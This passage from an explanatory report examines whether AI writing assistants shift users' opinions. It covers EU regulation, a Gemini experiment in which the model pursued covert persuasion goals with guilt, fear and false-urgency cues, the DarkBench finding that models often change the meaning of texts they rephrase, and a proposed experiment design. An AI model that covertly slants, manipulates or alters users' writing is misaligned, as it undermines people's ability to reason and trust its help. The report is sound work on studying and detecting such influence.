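| AI Act, Annex III | Stricter duties for systems intended to influence elections or voting | Ordinary assistants have no such purpose |
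| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | Assessment of systemic risks by platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users | Nobody has yet shown that biased edits harm rights or public debate |

The AI Act takes effect in stages. The duties for general-purpose models in Articles 53 and 55 have applied since August 2025. Article 50 and the duties linked to Annex III were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in late 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the Annex III duties. A delay would make little difference to ordinary writing assistants, which Annex III doesn't cover. It would matter more for a campaign that gave its supporters a tool for writing posts about its candidate, because Annex III might well cover that tool as one intended to influence votes.

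Disclosure under Article 50 would mainly help readers, and only a little, because a label that identifies a text as AI-produced doesn't show that the AI made the author sound surer than she was.

The Digital Services Act may reach further than Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest. They doubt that biased edits qualify as a systemic risk, partly because disinformation has to be false or misleading. But they also note that the law separately lists negative effects on civic discourse and elections, and a true but one-sided text could have such effects. The main gap is evidence that it does. The law's scope is a firmer limit, because word processors and email programs are not online platforms, however many people use their writing assistants.

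Sandra Wachter, a professor of technology and regulation who worked on the study, says in the University of Oxford's *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation* that the law "has yet to catch up with" this kind of influence. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act, which lets approved researchers obtain data from very large platforms, may be the most useful provision for now. With a platform's records of original and edited posts, they could measure whether its assistant shifts opinions in practice. But Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that the EU can enforce the law against large technology companies. They cite a report that every platform had withdrawn from a voluntary commitment to help fund an independent body that would give researchers access to data.

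## How could one test whether a writing assistant is manipulative?

A test has to measure how the assistant tries to influence writers separately from how far their views change as a result, because an assistant could use crude pressure and persuade nobody, or change opinions with suggestions that look harmless one at a time. Researchers at Google DeepMind measured both in a large experiment with a chatbot, but a slanted autocomplete doesn't need the techniques they looked for. An experiment designed for co-writing could cover much of what that study missed, and any company that sells a writing assistant could afford to run one.

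### Propensity and efficacy in conversation

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people. They ran nine studies, one each on public policy, finance and health in Britain, the United States and India. In their terms, a model's propensity is how often it uses manipulative techniques, and its efficacy is the resulting change in people's beliefs or actions. They consider attempted manipulation harmful even when it fails, because it disrespects the person's ability to reason.

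Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy studies, for example, they rated their support for letting the police use live facial recognition in public places. In the finance studies they divided a hypothetical sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two invented food supplements. About a third of the participants then read a set of cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Gemini for at least five rounds, and Gemini had a hidden instruction to win them over to one side. Gemini was also instructed to use manipulative techniques with half of these people, and not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone with the other half.

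Another language model then read Gemini's replies in the policy conversations and looked for eight manipulative cues:

- appeals to guilt
- appeals to fear
- maligning another group
- making people doubt their surroundings, such as the news media
- making people doubt their own perception
- false promises
- pressure to conform
- false urgency or scarcity

When Gemini was told to use manipulative cues, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one, compared with 8.8 percent when it was given only a covert goal. These rates are approximate because another model judged the replies. That judging model correctly classified 94.8 percent of clear examples labelled by outside experts, but agreed with human raters on only 57.3 percent of a deliberately difficult set.

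The table, calculated from the counts in the paper, shows how many people changed their views. "Changed sides" covers people who started against the promoted side and crossed the midpoint of the scale. "Became much firmer" covers people who were neutral or already on that side and moved at least halfway to the end of the scale.

| Domain and outcome | One-sided cards | Gemini with a covert goal only | Gemini told to use the cues |
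|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: became much firmer | 47% | 55% | 56% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: became much firmer | 17% | 42% | 49% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: became much firmer | 58% | 50% | 59% |

Participants also had a chance to act on their views. In the policy studies, about 40 percent of those who talked to Gemini agreed to sign a petition for the promoted side, compared with 34 percent of those who read the cards. Slightly more of them also donated part of their bonus (15 percent compared with 12), but chance could explain that difference. In the finance studies, about 61 percent of those who talked to Gemini staked extra money on their chosen investments, compared with 52 percent of the card readers. The health conversations had no clear effect on what people did.

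### The weak link between cues and persuasion

In the policy studies, telling Gemini to use manipulative cues more than tripled their frequency but did not significantly change how many people it persuaded. People were less likely to move towards Gemini's side in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources.

These correlations don't show that appeals to guilt backfire, because Gemini may have appealed to guilt when a participant was already resisting. The researchers also didn't correct for the number of correlations they examined.

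The link between manipulative cues and influence may be stronger in finance and health. In finance, significantly more people became much firmer in their views when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, and in health, significantly more changed sides. But Akbulut and colleagues counted cues only in the policy conversations, because they had checked the judging model only on that subject. Their conclusion that propensity does not reliably predict efficacy therefore rests mainly on one domain, though it is still a good reason not to treat a count of cues as a measure of influence.

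Results from one country may not carry over to another. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On policy and health, participants in India were more willing to act for the promoted side, although fewer of them had become much firmer in their views.

Every version of Gemini that participants talked to had a side to promote. The researchers tested a version without one in separate conversations with simulated users, where 1.9 percent of replies contained a cue. The human experiment therefore shows what Gemini can do for an operator who gives it a goal, but provides little evidence about how it influences people in ordinary use.

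### Why the cues would miss a slanted autocomplete

The mother's assistant suggested ending her sentence with "they hold every school to the same standard", which contains none of the eight cues. Twenty such suggestions, all true and all in favour of standardized testing, would not contain any either. The cues describe what one speaker does to another, whereas autocomplete continues the writer's own sentence, so it has little occasion to make her feel guilty or tell her that an offer ends tonight. It can influence her by bringing up some considerations and not others. An assistant like those in the Cornell experiments could therefore have a propensity close to zero on this measure and still change attitudes.

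A slant of this kind shows up only across many suggestions. If a balanced assistant were equally likely to suggest a point for or against testing, at least nine suggestions in a session of ten would support the same side only about 2 percent of the time. But counting the suggestions on each side isn't enough, because an assistant is supposed to follow the writer. After "I think these tests are useful because", it should suggest a reason in favour.

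A fairer measure would be to give the assistant a few hundred openings that support testing and the same number that criticise it, matched for length and confidence, and check how often it continues in the writer's direction. If it did so for 95 percent of the supportive openings and 70 percent of the critical ones, the gap of 25 percentage points would measure how much more readily it helps one side. For edits, the equivalent is the directional bias that Tsirtsis and colleagues measured.

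DeepMind's measure of efficacy can also miss an assistant's influence. It compares the chatbot with a set of one-sided cards, so an assistant exactly as influential as the cards would appear to have no effect. That comparison suits a study of what conversation adds to an argument. But a writer who asks for help with her sentences hasn't asked for one-sided arguments, so a test of writing assistants also needs a group that sees no arguments.

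Asking writers whether they noticed anything cannot replace these measurements. In the policy studies, participants rated the chatbot's balance and objectivity at 3.7 out of 5 when it had only a covert goal, and at 3.5 when it had been told to manipulate them. Noticing manipulation may not protect writers either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites research in which people who recognised a manipulative design still said that it had influenced them.

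### Benchmarks and company reports

Benchmarks, which put the same prompts to many models and score the answers, are much cheaper than experiments with people. *DarkBench* (Kran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) uses 660 prompts written to elicit "dark patterns", design tricks that steer users against their own intentions. Across 14 models, such patterns appeared in 48 percent of conversations. The category closest to writing help is "sneaking", where a model changes the meaning of a text it was asked to rephrase or summarise. It was also the most common, at 79 percent on average, ranging from 52 percent for GPT-4o to 94 percent for two Gemini models.

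These figures don't measure how often sneaking happens in normal use, because the researchers designed the prompts to provoke it, and the models date from 2024 or earlier. The score also doesn't record the direction of a change. A model that made every text a little vaguer could score the same as one that moved every text towards support for gun control.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models respect a user's values. Simulated users with odd priorities, such as caring more about palindromes than about money, asked for help with a decision. A model lost points if it steered them back towards conventional benefits. The average score was 42.1 percent. Anthropic's models supported users' agency best across the whole benchmark but did worst on this part, scoring 25.1 percent.

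A low score is hard to interpret, since a friend might also ask whether someone really wants to turn down a better salary for the sake of a palindrome. The researchers chose such values partly to avoid political and religious ones, where a model's moral judgements would have complicated the results, but this choice makes the test less informative about opinion writing. Each test is also a single request, so it can't detect influence that builds up over a session.

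Developers describe their own tests in system cards, the reports they publish with new models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model released in September, includes a test with 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for help from opposing political perspectives. Another Claude model judged whether the answers in each pair were similar in depth and quality. Mythos 5.1 was even-handed in 98.3 percent of cases, compared with 94.9 percent for its predecessor. The test is similar to the mirrored openings described above, and a developer could easily adapt it to autocomplete. But it covers complete answers to explicit requests, and a model could treat both sides equally well in those answers while still favoring one side in its half-sentence suggestions.

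The same report describes a test of whether the model could run an influence campaign. A version of the model without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds for harmful manipulation. The company called the result inconclusive because the test seems to have become so easy that it can't distinguish between strong models, and because it used simulated people as targets.

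Google DeepMind (2026) also has a threshold for harmful manipulation, which covers models that someone could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour systematically, in ways that could lead to severe harm. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists harmful manipulation among the dangerous capabilities it assesses. In April 2025, by contrast, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risk categories tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the document that governs its tests for severe risks. It said that it would deal with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse.

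The removal probably matters less for writing assistants than it seems to. Tests for severe risks are designed to detect whether a model could power a propaganda campaign. A company could run them carefully for years without learning that its email program makes people slightly more supportive of school tests.

### An experiment with writers

A company, regulator or university could test an assistant by giving it to randomly chosen writers. The researchers would first look for topics on which the assistant leans one way, by having it continue openings that argue opposite sides and edit existing texts. Before recruiting anyone, they would record which way they expect writers' opinions to shift on each topic. Otherwise, an assistant that made people more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism might appear to have no effect, because the two shifts could cancel out in the average.

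About three weeks before the writing session, participants would answer a survey with the relevant question hidden among many others. The researchers would then randomly assign them to four groups.

| Group | What participants do | Purpose | People needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | Write a short opinion piece alone | Shows how much views change without the assistant | 1,710 |
| Ordinary assistant | Write with the product exactly as customers get it, including its hidden instructions | Shows whether normal use changes views | 1,710 |
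| One-sided assistant | Write with the same product after the researchers instruct it to favour one side | Shows whether the experiment can detect influence | 390 |
| List of arguments | Read the suggestions that someone in the one-sided group saw, then write alone | Shows how much the arguments achieve by themselves | 390 |

The one-sided group matters most if the ordinary assistant seems to have no effect. If a strongly slanted assistant doesn't change anyone's views either, the topic or the survey was probably unsuitable, and the result for the ordinary assistant means little. The list group improves on the comparison in the Cornell study if each participant is paired with someone in the one-sided group and sees the same suggestions, one at a time and for the same length of time, so that nobody can skim them.

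One test would compare a writer's stance before and after editing. The software would save her draft, the assistant's version and the text she finally approves. Readers would rate the stance of each on a scale from 0 to 100, without knowing which is which. If her draft scores 62, the assistant's version 75 and the final text 73, the assistant added 13 points and her edits removed two. Inline completion leaves no separate draft, so readers would score the suggestions and compare the finished posts across groups.

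After writing, participants would rate their own views again, and the researchers would check whether these had moved in the predicted direction and whether they had moved towards both extremes.

A month later, participants would answer the same question in another survey, before anyone explains the study to them. An effect that has disappeared by then is less worrying than one that has lasted or grown, although a writer may have published a great deal before it faded.

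**Endorsement.** Finally, the researchers would tell participants who had an assistant which way it leaned, who (if anyone) had chosen that slant, and how far its users' views had moved on average. They could report only the average because any one writer's rating might have moved without the assistant. Everyone, including those who wrote alone, would then read the best arguments on both sides, rate their views again, and say whether they were content with how they had reached them.

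If the groups' views converge after this reading, the assistant's influence probably depended on what it left out.

### How many writers it takes

The number of people needed in each of two groups to detect a difference of d is roughly

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5 percent when there is no effect, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect that exists. Detecting an effect of d = 0.2, about what the 2023 social media experiment found for attitudes, takes about 390 people per group. Detecting an effect of 0.1 takes 1,570 per group, because halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed.

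Showing that an assistant has almost no effect is a different task. The researchers first have to decide how small an effect they would accept as negligible, say anything between −0.1 and 0.1. They then test whether the data rule out effects above 0.1 and also rule out effects below −0.1. If the true effect is zero, an 80 percent chance of passing both tests takes

n = 2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.1² ≈ 1,710

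people per group. The two groups that decide whether the ordinary assistant is harmless need this many. The other two only have to reveal a fairly strong effect.

The test would need 4,200 people to finish it, or 5,250 at the start if a fifth drop out before the last survey. Paying each person for twenty minutes at about $15 an hour, the rate Jakesch and colleagues paid, would cost roughly $26,000, plus the cost of the readers. Adjusting for people's earlier ratings could halve the number of participants needed. These figures are for one combined result across all the topics. A separate result for each of six topics would take more than 20,000 people in the two large groups alone.

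### Why a null result is not proof of safety

If an assistant shifts attitudes by d = 0.1, a study with 390 people per group has only about a 29 percent chance of detecting it. A company that wanted a favorable result could run a small study and truthfully report that it found no significant influence. The test for a negligible effect prevents this, since a small study will usually fail it.

But even an assistant that passes the test could have a noticeable effect on a large population. Suppose a million people are evenly split on an issue and their views follow a bell curve. A shift of just under 0.1 standard deviations would move nearly 40,000 of them across the midpoint. Testing against a stricter limit of 0.05 standard deviations would require about 6,850 people per group.

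Averages also hide effects on small groups, such as the vulnerable 2 percent of users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. If a writing assistant changed the views of 2 percent of writers by one standard deviation, the average would shift by only 0.02 standard deviations, far inside the limit. Researchers could look separately at people who seem vulnerable, such as those who accept nearly every suggestion, but they would have to guess in advance who is vulnerable.

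A result also applies only to the topics, countries, versions and lengths of use that the researchers tested. The assistant might have a different effect after its next update, or in a product with different hidden instructions.

A large shift in writers' beliefs doesn't by itself show that an assistant is manipulative. An investigator would also need the assistant's hidden instructions, a record of what its training rewarded, versions from before and after that training, and evidence of what the company knew about the assistant's leanings. Outsiders usually can't get all of these unless the company gives them access.

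### What simulated users can replace

Simulated users are cheap enough for a company to run thousands of sessions before every release and look for topics, instructions or kinds of writer that make the assistant's suggestions slanted. They also allow tests that would be unethical with people. *CogManip* (2026), a benchmark of manipulation over several rounds of conversation, used a model as the user so that nobody would be exposed to emotional coercion.

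Simulated writers also suit the test for intent that Carroll and colleagues describe, because repeating the test with hundreds of them would help to distinguish a persistent strategy from a coincidence.

Simulated users can change the behaviour that researchers want to measure. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their human participants with models, the share of Gemini's replies that contained manipulative cues rose from 30.3 to 64.5 percent under explicit instructions, and from 8.8 to 22.3 percent with only a covert goal. The cues were still more common under explicit instructions, so simulations may be good enough to compare versions of an assistant, but they overstated how often people would encounter the cues.

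Simulated participants are even less suitable for measuring efficacy. Some had instructions saying that they knew little about the subject and tended to accept advice, so any change in their stated opinions would mostly reflect those instructions. The researchers avoided this problem by using the simulations only to count cues. A simulated writer also can't show whether a real writer will remember her post instead of the facts a month later, or resent how she came to agree with it.

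Simulations can also miss rare cases. Williams and colleagues argue that the best way to find harmful habits a model learned in training is to test it on conversations like those it trained on. Usually only the developer has those conversations.

A sensible approach would be to run simulations and mirrored openings on every new version, then run experiments with people on the topics that showed the largest slant. The developer can fix any problem found in simulation without waiting for an experiment, but a simulation that finds no problem doesn't establish whether the assistant changes what its users believe.
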